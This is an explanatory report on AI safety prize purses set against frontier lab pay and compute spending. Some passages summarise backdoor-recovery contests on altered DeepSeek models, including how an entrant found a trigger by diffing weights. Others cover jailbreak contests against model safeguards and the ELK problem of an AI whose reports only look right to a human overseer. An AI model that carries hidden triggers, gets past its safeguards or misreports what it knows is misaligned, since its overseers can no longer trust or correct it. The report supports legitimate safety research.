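# AI Safety Prizes Compared with Frontier Lab Pay and Compute Budgets

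## What is an AI safety prize, and how much have such prizes paid?

AI safety is research on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend or because people misuse them. Most AI safety researchers live on salaries and grants. A small share of the money goes to prizes, in which a sponsor names a problem and pays a set sum to whoever solves it or comes closest. Over the past decade, charities, AI companies, a trading firm and the US government have sponsored such prizes, ranging from a few thousand dollars to $29.5 million.

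Whether that is a lot depends on what else the same people could earn. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), pay their staff more than a million dollars a year on average and spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing. A sponsor competes with those sums when trying to draw the labs' researchers away from their ordinary work, but not when trying to attract students or hobbyists.

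### Prizes, bounties and grants

An *inducement prize* is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for meeting a stated goal. For example, in February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released several language models containing backdoors, secret triggers that make a model behave in a way it otherwise would not, and offered money to people who could work out the triggers. A *recognition prize* rewards work already done. One example was the Distill Prize, for clear explanations of machine learning. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended a $25,000 contribution to it in March 2017 because of its interest in risks from advanced AI (*Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*). That contribution was a *grant*, meaning money paid before the work is done, whatever the result. The British government's Alignment Project also pays by grant.

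A *bounty* is a standing offer to pay for each valid finding, such as a flaw in a model's safeguards. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to "jailbreak" AI models, which means writing prompts that get past their safeguards. In one $40,000 contest, it set aside $3,000 for each model and divided the money among all the successful attacks on that model. One model was successfully attacked 1,723 times, so each attack earned $1.74.

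Sponsors use the words "prize" and "bounty" loosely. MIT researchers offered a "bounty" that only the best entry could win, which makes it an inducement prize. The US military's research agency gave companies $1 million "prizes" before they had built anything, which makes those closer to grants. The distinction matters because a sponsor loses its money if a grant produces nothing, but if a prize entry fails, the sponsor keeps the money and the entrant loses the time spent on it.

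Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, calls these push and pull funding. Pull works better when the sponsor cannot guess who will win (otherwise it could fund them directly) and when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Publicity also helps, since reputation can draw more effort than the cash alone would justify. But competitors have reason to hide early results, so several teams may duplicate intermediate work, and people without savings cannot spend a year working for a prize they may not win.

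Delaney also argues that a sponsor whose investments are growing fast saves money by paying later, perhaps more than halving the cost. A commenter on the post objected that this holds only if the sponsor expects better returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, an entrant values £1 million today as much as £2 million next year, and the delay saves nothing.

Comparing prizes with salaries requires three more terms. The *purse* is the total cash that a prize offers, which may differ from what the sponsor pays out. *Opportunity cost* is the value of what a person or lab would otherwise have done with the same time or chips. It may be close to nothing for a student with a free month, but for a lab employee it includes a month of lab pay. *Redirected effort* is work that happens only because of the prize. Delaney notes that a prize does not necessarily cause the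 work that wins it. A team that would have built the same system anyway can collect the full purse without redirecting any effort. A prize can also redirect the effort of teams that win nothing, since forty teams may change their plans and the sponsor may pay only seven of them.

### Early contests, 2021 to 2024

Small non-profits ran the first AI safety contests with substantial prizes. In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced its Visible Thoughts bounty. MIRI wanted a dataset of interactive stories in which the writer explained the reasoning behind each step, so that researchers could train a model to show its own reasoning. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten complete stories, each about a thousand steps long, and a further $1 million to anyone who could produce them at scale. Because MIRI set a fixed price per story, the bounty resembled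 a purchase order more than a competition.

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows. Suppose that an AI guards a diamond and a thief tampers with the camera, so that the picture still shows the diamond in place. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but training can reward only answers that look right to a human watching the camera. The center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposed training method that its researchers could not quickly defeat with a counterexample. It received 197 proposals, gave 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000, and gave another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

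Later in 2022 a group of researchers centred on New York University opened the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks are unusual, and they might reveal flaws that would grow as the models did. The organisers divided a prize pool of $250,000 into one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 each and up to ten third prizes of $5,000 each. They judged that no entry met the standard for a grand or second prize, and awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, for a total of $55,000.

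The largest offer of that year came from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 it offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and the fund never paid a prize. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023. It offered six fixed prizes totaling $225,000, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, and awarded them all. One of the top prizes went to an essay arguing that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. The other went to a critique of an argument that used an analogy with human evolution to predict a sudden AI catastrophe.

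The next contests moved from essays towards work that judges could measure. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a 2023–24 competition in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The organisers planted "trojans", a kind of backdoor, in an image classifier, and entrants had to produce pictures that would help people recognise the trigger. The organisers tested the pictures on 100 workers, who each answered 12 multiple-choice questions with eight options. The organisers' own best method had led workers to the right answer 49% of the time. The best entry to beat that record would win $4,000 and authorship of the follow-up report. Four entries succeeded, and one set a new record. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, opened SafeBench, which offered $250,000 for new tests of AI safety, in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

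### Recent prizes

Jane Street's puzzle shows how much work modest prize money can attract, and how hard the problems have become. Delaney puts the prize money at $50,000 and names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as co-organiser. Jane Street trained a different backdoor into each of three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters whose weights anyone may download, and added a much smaller model as a warm-up. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a pair of entrants writing as zxsimon, reports that the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to make the models. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $40,000, or 80% of the prize money.

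The contestant tushard relayed the organisers' results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved the warm-up, in which the first 15 digits of pi made the model recite the golden ratio in English. Three people solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the second or third.

The answer to the first large model was a grid of dots and letter Os. When given one, the model treated it as a position in Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die by fixed rules, and computed the next position. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant, saladino93, found this. The entrant spent most of a month studying the model's responses and internal activity without success. On the last day, saladino93 subtracted the weights of the public DeepSeek model from those of the altered one, leaving only Jane Street's changes, and looked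 for the words and symbols to which those changes responded most strongly. Letter Os kept appearing, and Google's Gemini model then suggested the Game of Life. The whole attempt cost saladino93 a few hundred euros.

The pair behind zxsimon's account went further and spent more, renting a cloud GPU node and rewriting a standard attack to run on a model of this size. For each of the three models, they found a string of symbols that reliably produced odd output. They were fairly confident about one of the three. But their candidate for the first model had nothing to do with the Game of Life, and the organisers credited no one with a full solution to the other two. The contest was very hard to win because contestants could not easily tell a planted backdoor from an ordinary quirk of a large model. It was easy to judge because Jane Street had planted the backdoors itself.

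At least one imitator has followed. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, posted on the forum of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently in July 2026, offered a reward for recovering a single hidden trigger. The reward doubled daily up to 20 July. Its sponsors had run published backdoor scanners against their model. Every scanner that could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The sponsors wrote that they could not recover the trigger by analysis themselves.

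The largest recent prize fund specifically for AI safety research comes from Martian, an interpretability start-up, which announced $1 million for work on understanding how language models write computer code, with applications due by February 2026. Martian chose code because researchers can test whether a program runs correctly and follow its execution step by step, which gives them a reliable way to check an explanation. It wanted entrants to address four failings: findings that do not hold beyond the cases that suggested them, tools that engineers do not use, explanations that cover only narrow tasks, and methods too laborious for the largest models. Its suggested directions, which were optional, included tests comparing interpretability with simpler methods.

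Martian's $1 million covers both grants for promising research and awards for completed work, and it will judge both by how much progress a paper could make on the four problems. In its announcement, Martian did not specify the split between the two or name any recipients, so the prize money could be well below $1 million. The criteria also leave much to judgement, unlike Jane Street's. Delaney expects this difficulty across most alignment research (the part of AI safety concerned with giving AI systems the aims their makers intend), because sponsors cannot yet describe a solution in enough detail to set technical criteria for winning. A panel of experts can choose winners instead, but entrants may then work at impressing the panel.

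Frontier labs mostly offer prizes for finding flaws in their models. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack new safeguards on its Claude model. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels of the test and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every question. In about a week, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the test. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000, nearly twice what it had advertised. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to defeat its models' safeguards on ten biology questions. Both labs were paying for information about their own products that they could use immediately.

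### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was far larger than any of these. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, ran the two-year contest with ARPA-H, its civilian counterpart for health. Teams had to build systems that would find and repair security flaws in widely used software without human help.

The contest concerns software security, which overlaps only partly with AI safety. It used AI models to fix ordinary programs written in C and Java, and did not test whether the models were honest or obeyed their operators. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, pointed to adversaries who "use AI to amplify their exploits", and software with fewer holes limits the damage that such attackers, or a badly behaved AI system, could do. The contest belongs in a comparison of prizes mainly because it shows what a government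 has been willing to pay.

DARPA changed the plan several times before anyone competed. At the launch, it intended to fund up to seven small companies through an existing research programme and pay up to five semifinalists (DARPA, 2023). By December, it had replaced the research funding with seven $1 million awards for small businesses and raised the number of $2 million semifinal prizes from five to seven (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes*, 2023). This brought the total prize money to $29.5 million, including the $7 million for small businesses (DARPA, *AIxCC*).

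The prize money was awarded in three stages. In March 2024 DARPA (2024) announced the seven companies that would receive $1 million each to develop their systems. At the semifinal that August, DARPA (2024) named seven teams that would receive $2 million each and advance to the final. For the final, DARPA (2025) set prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Team Atlanta won in August 2025, Trail of Bits came second and Theori third (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). At the same event the two agencies added another $1.4 million for teams that integrated their systems into real critical software.

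The challenge's website, AIxCC, lists the seven small-business winners, so each team's total over the two years can be calculated. The table lists the finalists in the order they finished.

| Team | Who they were | Small-business award | Semifinal | Final | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities | none | $2M | $4M | $6M |
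| Trail of Bits | New York security company | $1M | $2M | $3M | $6M |
| Theori | US and South Korean security company | none | $2M | $1.5M | $3.5M |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | Academic team | none | $2M | none | $2M |
| Shellphish | Three US universities | $1M | $2M | none | $3M |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Academic team | $1M | $2M | none | $3M |
| Lacrosse | Smart Information Flow Technologies, a company | $1M | $2M | none | $3M |
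| Zellic, Versatil and Panacea | Did not reach the final | $1M each | none | none | $1M each |

Trail of Bits, in second place, received as much as the winner. The fourth-place team received less than the three teams that finished behind it, because those three had won small-business awards and it had not. DARPA paid out 71% of the prize money before the final began. The early payments kept teams going. Arizona State University's *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* describes the 25 professors, researchers and students of Shellphish waiting to hear whether they would get the $2 million "that would enable them to continue their work".

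Sources disagree on how many teams entered. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest based on access to the organisers' database and all seven finalists, counts 42. CyberScoop, a trade publication, reported 90, which may include teams that registered but never competed. None of the finalists was a frontier lab; *SoK* classes three as academic, three as industrial and one as mixed.

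Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part as suppliers. Each donated $350,000 in language model credits for the final, or $50,000 per finalist, after smaller credits for the semifinal. The credits for the final were worth $1.05 million at list price, equal to about 3.6% of the cash purse, and presumably cost the labs less than that to provide. Microsoft contributed cloud credits at the semifinal and advised organisers and contestants. Zhang and colleagues report that each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models in the scored round. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the teams' combined spending at $359,000, well under half of what they were allowed, with only $82,000 going to language models.

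The scoring took a lot of design work. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew most of the answers in advance, as Jane Street had. A system earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw existed and up to six for a repair that removed it without breaking the program. It could earn up to seven more for linking related findings correctly, and lose as many for linking them wrongly. Late answers lost up to half their value. Guessing also lowered the score, though only slightly at first. A system that was right half the time lost 6% of its score on that program, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. In the semifinal, teams could score for a repair only if they had first proved the flaw themselves, which put systems that were good at repairing but poor at searching at a disadvantage. The organisers corrected this for the final and held three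 unscored practice rounds. Running the competition for two years involved more than 100 organisations, and the prize money does not include that expense.

The teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. Some of the improvement must have come from better language models, which the labs would have released anyway, so it overstates what DARPA's money bought.

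### Sums offered and sums paid

The next table lists the contests from the largest offer to the smallest. The ELK contest had no fixed prize pool, so the table ranks it by the amount it paid. A dash marks an unknown value.

| Prize and sponsor | Years | Task | Offered | Paid | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA and ARPA-H | 2023–25 | Find and repair software flaws automatically | $29.5M | $29.5M | 42 teams |
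| Worldview prize, FTX Future Fund | 2022 | Change the fund's forecasts about AI | $15,000 to $1.5M per prize | $0 | – |
| Visible Thoughts, MIRI | 2021 | Write stories annotated with reasoning | $1.2M | – | – |
| Interpretability prize, Martian | to 2026 | Explain how models write code | $1M, including grants | – | – |
| ELK, Alignment Research Center | 2022 | Train an AI to report what it knows | $5,000 to $50,000 per proposal | $274,000 | 197 |
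| Inverse Scaling Prize, NYU-led group | 2022–23 | Find tasks that larger models do worse | $250,000 | $55,000 | – |
| SafeBench, Center for AI Safety | 2024–25 | Build tests of AI safety | $250,000 | – | – |
| AI Worldviews, Open Philanthropy | 2023 | Essays on AI timelines and risk | $225,000 | $225,000 | – |
| Backdoor recovery, Hugging Face forum | 2026 | Recover one hidden trigger | $51,200 | – | – |
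| Backdoor puzzle, Jane Street and Patel | 2026 | Recover hidden triggers in three models | $50,000 | – | – |
| Jailbreaking contest, Gray Swan | – | Break models' safeguards | $40,000 | – | – |
| Safeguards test, Anthropic | 2025 | Break Claude's safeguards | $30,000 | $55,000 | 339 people |
| Trojan contest, MIT CSAIL | 2023–24 | Help people to recognise planted triggers | $4,000 | – | – |

DARPA's software-security contest accounts for nearly all the confirmed prize money. The other confirmed payments total $609,000, about a fiftieth of DARPA's purse. The largest of these payouts was ELK's $274,000, although sponsors have advertised $1 million or more at least three times.

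The gap between the money offered and the money paid depends mostly on the contest's rules. DARPA and Open Philanthropy promised fixed sums to the best entries, regardless of their quality, and both paid in full. The Inverse Scaling organisers required entries to meet a standard, and paid 22% of their prize money. Setting a standard protects the sponsor from paying for mediocre work, but entrants should then discount the advertised figure heavily. The Future Fund's entrants also bore the risk that the sponsor would collapse, as it did. Sponsors can lower entrants' risk by paying for partial progress, as ARC Prize (2026) did in a contest outside AI safety, with $37,500 for the leading open-source entries halfway through.

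A typical participant received much less than any of these totals. At least 32 of the 42 AIxCC entrants got nothing, and so did 141 of the 197 who sent proposals to the ELK contest, so the median entrant in each received nothing. Among winners, the median AIxCC finalist received $3 million over two years, usually to be shared among a large team. The median award in Open Philanthropy's contest was $37,500, and every winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize received $5,000. These three contests and ELK paid 83 teams or individuals, and the median recipient got about $5,000. Excluding DARPA's ten recipients does not change that median.

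## What do frontier researchers earn, and what do their labs spend on compute?

Anthropic's employees cost the company $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 each per month. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, took these figures from Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering. At that rate, an employee costs $1.28 million a year, and the $5,000 that a typical prize-winner received would pay for about a day and a half of one employee's time.

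The closest equivalent figure for OpenAI is for 2025 and counts only stock-based compensation, which is pay in company shares or rights to them. It averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. That was the highest average of any major technology start-up in recent history. Google was next, at about $250,000 in today's dollars around the time it went public. OpenAI also pays salaries, which start above $200,000 for many roles, so average total compensation was probably $1.7 million or more.

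The labs can pay this much because they have few employees relative to their revenue. In May 2026 Anthropic was earning roughly $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's costs and growth. Most of that revenue goes to computing, but a lab earning $14 million per employee can still easily outbid a university or charity for researchers.

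### Averages, stock and seniority

Both averages cover the whole company. Anthropic's quarterly bill and monthly average together imply about 5,300 employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers. Researchers probably earn more than the average, but neither figure shows how much more.

A few very large packages also pull the average up. If ten of Anthropic's 5,300 employees each earned $50 million a year, they would add $94,000 to the average. Packages can be even larger. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. The median employee therefore probably earns less than $1.28 million.

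Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. The article treats this as salary, so stock may be extra. Junior researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose model Jane Street altered for its puzzle, earn $100,000 to $200,000. Further up the pay scale, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures told Fortune that research scientists at a late-stage start-up could get stock grants of $2 million to $4 million.

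Stock in a grant of that kind normally *vests*, meaning that the employee comes to own it in instalments, commonly over four years, and loses the rest by leaving early. A $2 million grant that vests over four years is worth $500,000 a year at the price on the day of the grant. Under accounting rules, the company generally values the shares on that day and spreads the cost over the vesting period. If the share price then rises fivefold, the employee gains $2.5 million a year in stock while the company still records $500,000.

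This gap could be large at Anthropic, because the company's value rose quickly in 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports a loss of $80 billion for the first half of the year, mostly a paper loss on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares and that gain value as the shares do. Employees who joined before the rise may be earning several times what the accounts record. A researcher who resigned to work on a prize would give up unvested shares at today's price, so $1.28 million probably understates the cost of leaving for long-serving staff.

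Anthropic's third-quarter results also allow a rough split of pay between stock and cash. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Excluding stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, the company had an operating margin of 15%, or a profit of about $2.55 billion. The adjustments therefore total about $3.1 billion, which leaves $1.1 billion for stock after subtracting the charitable charge, assuming that Anthropic made no other large adjustment. Stock would then be about two-thirds of employee costs, or $830,000 per person per year, with about another $450,000 in salary, bonus and benefits.

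The $1.7 billion cannot include the whole donation-matching charge, because the charge is larger. In one quarter, Anthropic set aside more for charities its employees chose than it spent on their pay. Adding the charge would bring the cost to about $2.8 million per employee per year, although the added money goes to the charities.

### Pay outside the labs

Doctoral students are paid much less. The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship paid a stipend of $37,000 a year in 2025, and Britain's public research funder set a minimum stipend of £20,780 for 2025–26. An average Anthropic employee costs as much as 35 American fellows. OpenAI has advertised an engineering internship at $60 an hour, which would be about $125,000 over a full working year. A student can therefore earn more from a summer at a lab than a small prize is likely to pay, but few students get those internships.

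Academics earn more, though far less than lab researchers. An assistant professor of computer science at an American research university typically earns somewhat over $100,000 for a nine-month academic year, and can add summer pay from grants. Professors also have job security and can choose their own research topics. They may value a prize most as funding for students and computing.

Non-profit safety organisations cannot offer shares, which are the largest part of lab pay. Their research jobs commonly pay between about $100,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars. Some compete with the labs for the same people and pay more as a result, so a year's work by a small team there could easily cost more than most prizes offer.

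Governments have less freedom to set pay. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce, and most federal salaries could not exceed $195,200 that year. Staff at both bodies would gain more from a prize, relative to their pay, than lab employees would. But civil servants often need permission for outside paid work, and they could hardly enter a contest that their own government was judging.

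| Who | Annual pay | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Average Anthropic employee, 2026 | $1.28M | All compensation |
| Average OpenAI employee, 2025 | $1.5M | Stock only |
| Junior researcher, OpenAI or Anthropic | About $350,000 | Probably salary only |
| Junior researcher, DeepSeek | $100,000–200,000 | Salary and extra monthly payments |
| US federal employee, 2025 | Up to $195,200 | Salary, for most posts |
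| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff, 2025 | £65,000–145,000 | Salary and allowances |
| US assistant professor, computer science | Somewhat over $100,000 | Nine months' salary |
| US doctoral fellow, 2025 | $37,000 | Stipend |

### Compute spending

Anthropic spends nearly six times as much on computing as on its staff. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. TMTPost's Chinese news brief *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* gives the figure from the company's filing as $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue. The share was 48% in the second quarter, for which Tully puts the cost of compute at $5.6 billion.

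Some of the increase came from higher prices. About half of the $9.9 billion went to short-term commitments, and Nolan reports that Anthropic says compute bought this way "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. So the 77% rise in spending between the two quarters probably overstates the growth in computing power. The premium also indicates that Anthropic was short of chips.

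OpenAI's budget is larger, with about $50 billion committed to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That implies about $17 billion for 2025, which fits the company's audited accounts. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development that year and $6.05 billion for serving customers, a total of $16.6 billion. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI's overall spending in 2025 was $34 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

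The two companies' totals are not strictly comparable. Both sell access to their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic counts all the revenue from those sales and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI's 2025 spending therefore leaves out some computing that Anthropic would have included.

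Google does not report DeepMind's compute spending separately, so this section uses chip estimates instead. Epoch AI measures each lab's capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The plausible range for DeepMind is about 1 million to 2.5 million, so DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI.

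### How much goes to research

Much of this computing serves customers. A prize for safety research competes more directly with *research compute*, which a lab uses for experiments and training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, which puts research at about 60% of the total. Epoch AI based the estimate on press reports and calls it somewhat speculative. Research's share may have fallen since, because Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone was nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025, and serving more customers requires more chips.

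Estimates differ on how much of OpenAI's compute spending went to research. Its payments to Microsoft suggest 64% in 2025, if the research payments were all for computing. Zitron believes they were most likely for training models, but the accounts do not specify this. Epoch AI concludes from other reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. By either estimate, the company spent at least $8 billion on research compute in 2025.

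Only a small part of that would have gone on training the models that OpenAI released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research compute spending went on *final training runs*, which produce released models. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion. For two Chinese companies, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The rest went on trying out ideas at smaller scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the companies never released.

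MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research spending when they sold shares to the public. To estimate the cost of each final run, Denain and Wu started from the number of calculations it required:

cost = calculations in the run ÷ calculations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

These chips can perform about a quadrillion calculations a second at their peak, but a training run achieves perhaps 15% to 35% of that. If a run needs 10²⁴ calculations, the chips reach 25% of their peak, and each chip costs $2 an hour, the run takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different assumptions about efficiency and price. They compared the results with research spending from a period starting one quarter earlier, because companies pay for a model's development before they release it.

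The estimates are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training might have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and falls to 12.2% if that model's family is excluded. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so experiments may account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

Still, final runs took less than a quarter of the research budget at all three companies. A lab can divide its experiments into small pieces, unlike a final run, so it could lend a safety team enough chips for a modest experiment without delaying its next model much. A prize sponsor who wants a lab to run such an experiment needs to cover only the value of what the lab would otherwise have done with those chips.

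### Compute per researcher

Lab researchers have far more computing power than most prizes could buy. OpenAI's 2025 research compute came to $2.1 million to $2.6 million for each of its 4,000 employees, depending on which estimate of the research share is right. Most of them were probably not researchers. If a third were, each researcher had $6 million to $8 million of research compute a year, several times the average employee's pay. At the end of the year, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 220 H100 chips for research per employee.

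These are averages too, and a large experiment may use more computing than many smaller ones combined. But they show that someone who quit a lab to enter Martian's $1 million interpretability contest would lose not only a salary but also access to computing worth several times the entire fund. The loss of computing matters less for a project that needs few chips, such as a mathematical argument or an analysis of a small model.

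Little is known about how much of this computing goes to safety. OpenAI made the best-known commitment in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The compute was to be provided over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. Jan Leike, who had led it, said on leaving that the team had been struggling for compute.

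Even a kept promise would have shrunk quickly in relative terms. OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI. A fifth of that would have been about 1% of what it had two years later. (The promise may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the share larger.)

None of the spending figures for OpenAI or Anthropic separates safety from other research, and any division would be debatable. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. If 1% of Anthropic's compute spending went to safety, that would be $99 million a quarter, over three times the total prize money in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

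### Purses in hours of lab spending

Anthropic's $9.9 billion comes to about $108 million a day over the 92-day quarter, or $4.5 million an hour. The AI Cyber Challenge's $29.5 million in prize money would cover about six and a half hours of that spending, or a little over a day and a half of Anthropic's payroll. At OpenAI's planned 2026 rate of about $137 million a day, it would cover just over five hours.

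The table converts several prizes in the same way. The last column gives how long each sum would pay for one average Anthropic employee.

| Prize | Sum | Anthropic's compute | Anthropic's payroll | One Anthropic employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5M | 6.6 hours | 1.6 days | 23 years |
| Martian, including grants | $1M | 13 minutes | 78 minutes | 9 months |
| ELK, amount paid | $274,000 | 3.7 minutes | 21 minutes | 2.6 months |
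| SafeBench | $250,000 | 3.3 minutes | 19 minutes | 2.3 months |
| Jane Street | $50,000 | 40 seconds | 4 minutes | 14 days |
| Median award in four contests | $5,000 | 4 seconds | 23 seconds | 1.4 days |

If only half of Anthropic's compute spending is for research, the DARPA purse equals about 13 hours of research compute.

The comparison also changes quickly. In 2023, when DARPA settled on its purse, the money would have covered 25 days of Anthropic's compute spending at that year's average rate. Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If that continued, a fixed purse would shrink by three-quarters each year relative to Anthropic's compute budget. A purse that a sponsor announced now and paid in two years would then be much smaller relative to a lab's budget.

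Judging by these ratios, no existing prize could pay for a lab to change its business. A prize could still be large enough to fund research, because it need only cover one project. DARPA's prize money would pay 23 average Anthropic employees for a year, or about 800 American doctoral stipends. Many projects also need little compute. In the scored round of the AI Cyber Challenge, all the finalists together spent about as much on compute as Anthropic spends in five minutes.

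The rental price of chips can also understate what a lab gives up by lending them. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in a quarter when it spent $9.9 billion on compute. If half of that compute served customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about $3.40, so diverting those chips to a prize entry could cost the company several times their rent in lost sales. Leaving chips unused would not save it much either, because it cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion in long-term infrastructure deals that Tully counts. While chips are scarce, a lab that lends them gives up the revenue or research they would have produced, whereas a student who rents the same number pays only the rent.

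## How large must a purse be to cover a team's costs?

A team deciding whether to enter a contest can weigh what it expects to gain against what it gives up. Suppose it has a chance p of winning a purse P. Winning may also bring benefits other than cash, such as reputation or customers, worth B. Taking part may bring benefits worth R whether or not the team wins, such as skills or a publishable paper. The costs are W, the pay that the members forgo, and C, the compute bill. A team that cares only about its average outcome enters if:

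p(P + B) + R ≥ W + C

The *break-even purse* is the smallest purse that meets this condition:

P = (W + C − R)/p − B

If cash is the team's only gain, B and R are zero, and the break-even purse is (W + C)/p, the cost of entering divided by the chance of winning.

### Students and frontier researchers

Two doctoral students who could each earn $60,000 a year would forgo $60,000 between them by spending six months on an entry. With $10,000 of compute, entering would cost them $70,000. If they had a one-in-ten chance of winning, the purse would have to be at least $700,000 for them to break even on average.

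That is 14 times what Jane Street offered for its backdoor puzzle, even though the students' pay is modest. If they would otherwise have lived on the American fellowship stipend of $37,000 a year, the break-even purse falls to $470,000. If they can count the work towards their theses without losing pay, it falls to $100,000. With the pay first assumed, a top SafeBench prize of $50,000 would add only $5,000 to their expected winnings, so they would need some other benefit to make up for the remaining $65,000 of their costs.

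Five frontier researchers who spend a year on an entry forgo $6.4 million, at Anthropic's average of $1.28 million per employee. If they also need $5 million of compute, their total cost is $11.4 million. The break-even purse is then $57 million if they have a one-in-five chance of winning and $228 million if they have a one-in-twenty chance. The whole purse of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was $29.5 million, and its first prize was $4 million.

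The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of entering | Purse at one in five | Purse at one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five average employees, one year, $5M of compute | $11.4M | $57M | $228M |
| Junior researchers on $350,000 | $6.75M | $34M | $135M |
| Three months, with a quarter of the compute | $2.85M | $14M | $57M |
| No compute bill | $6.4M | $32M | $128M |
| $7M of compute per researcher | $41.4M | $207M | $828M |
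| Unvested shares double the pay forgone | $17.8M | $89M | $356M |
| Taking part is worth $1M | $11.4M | $52M | $208M |
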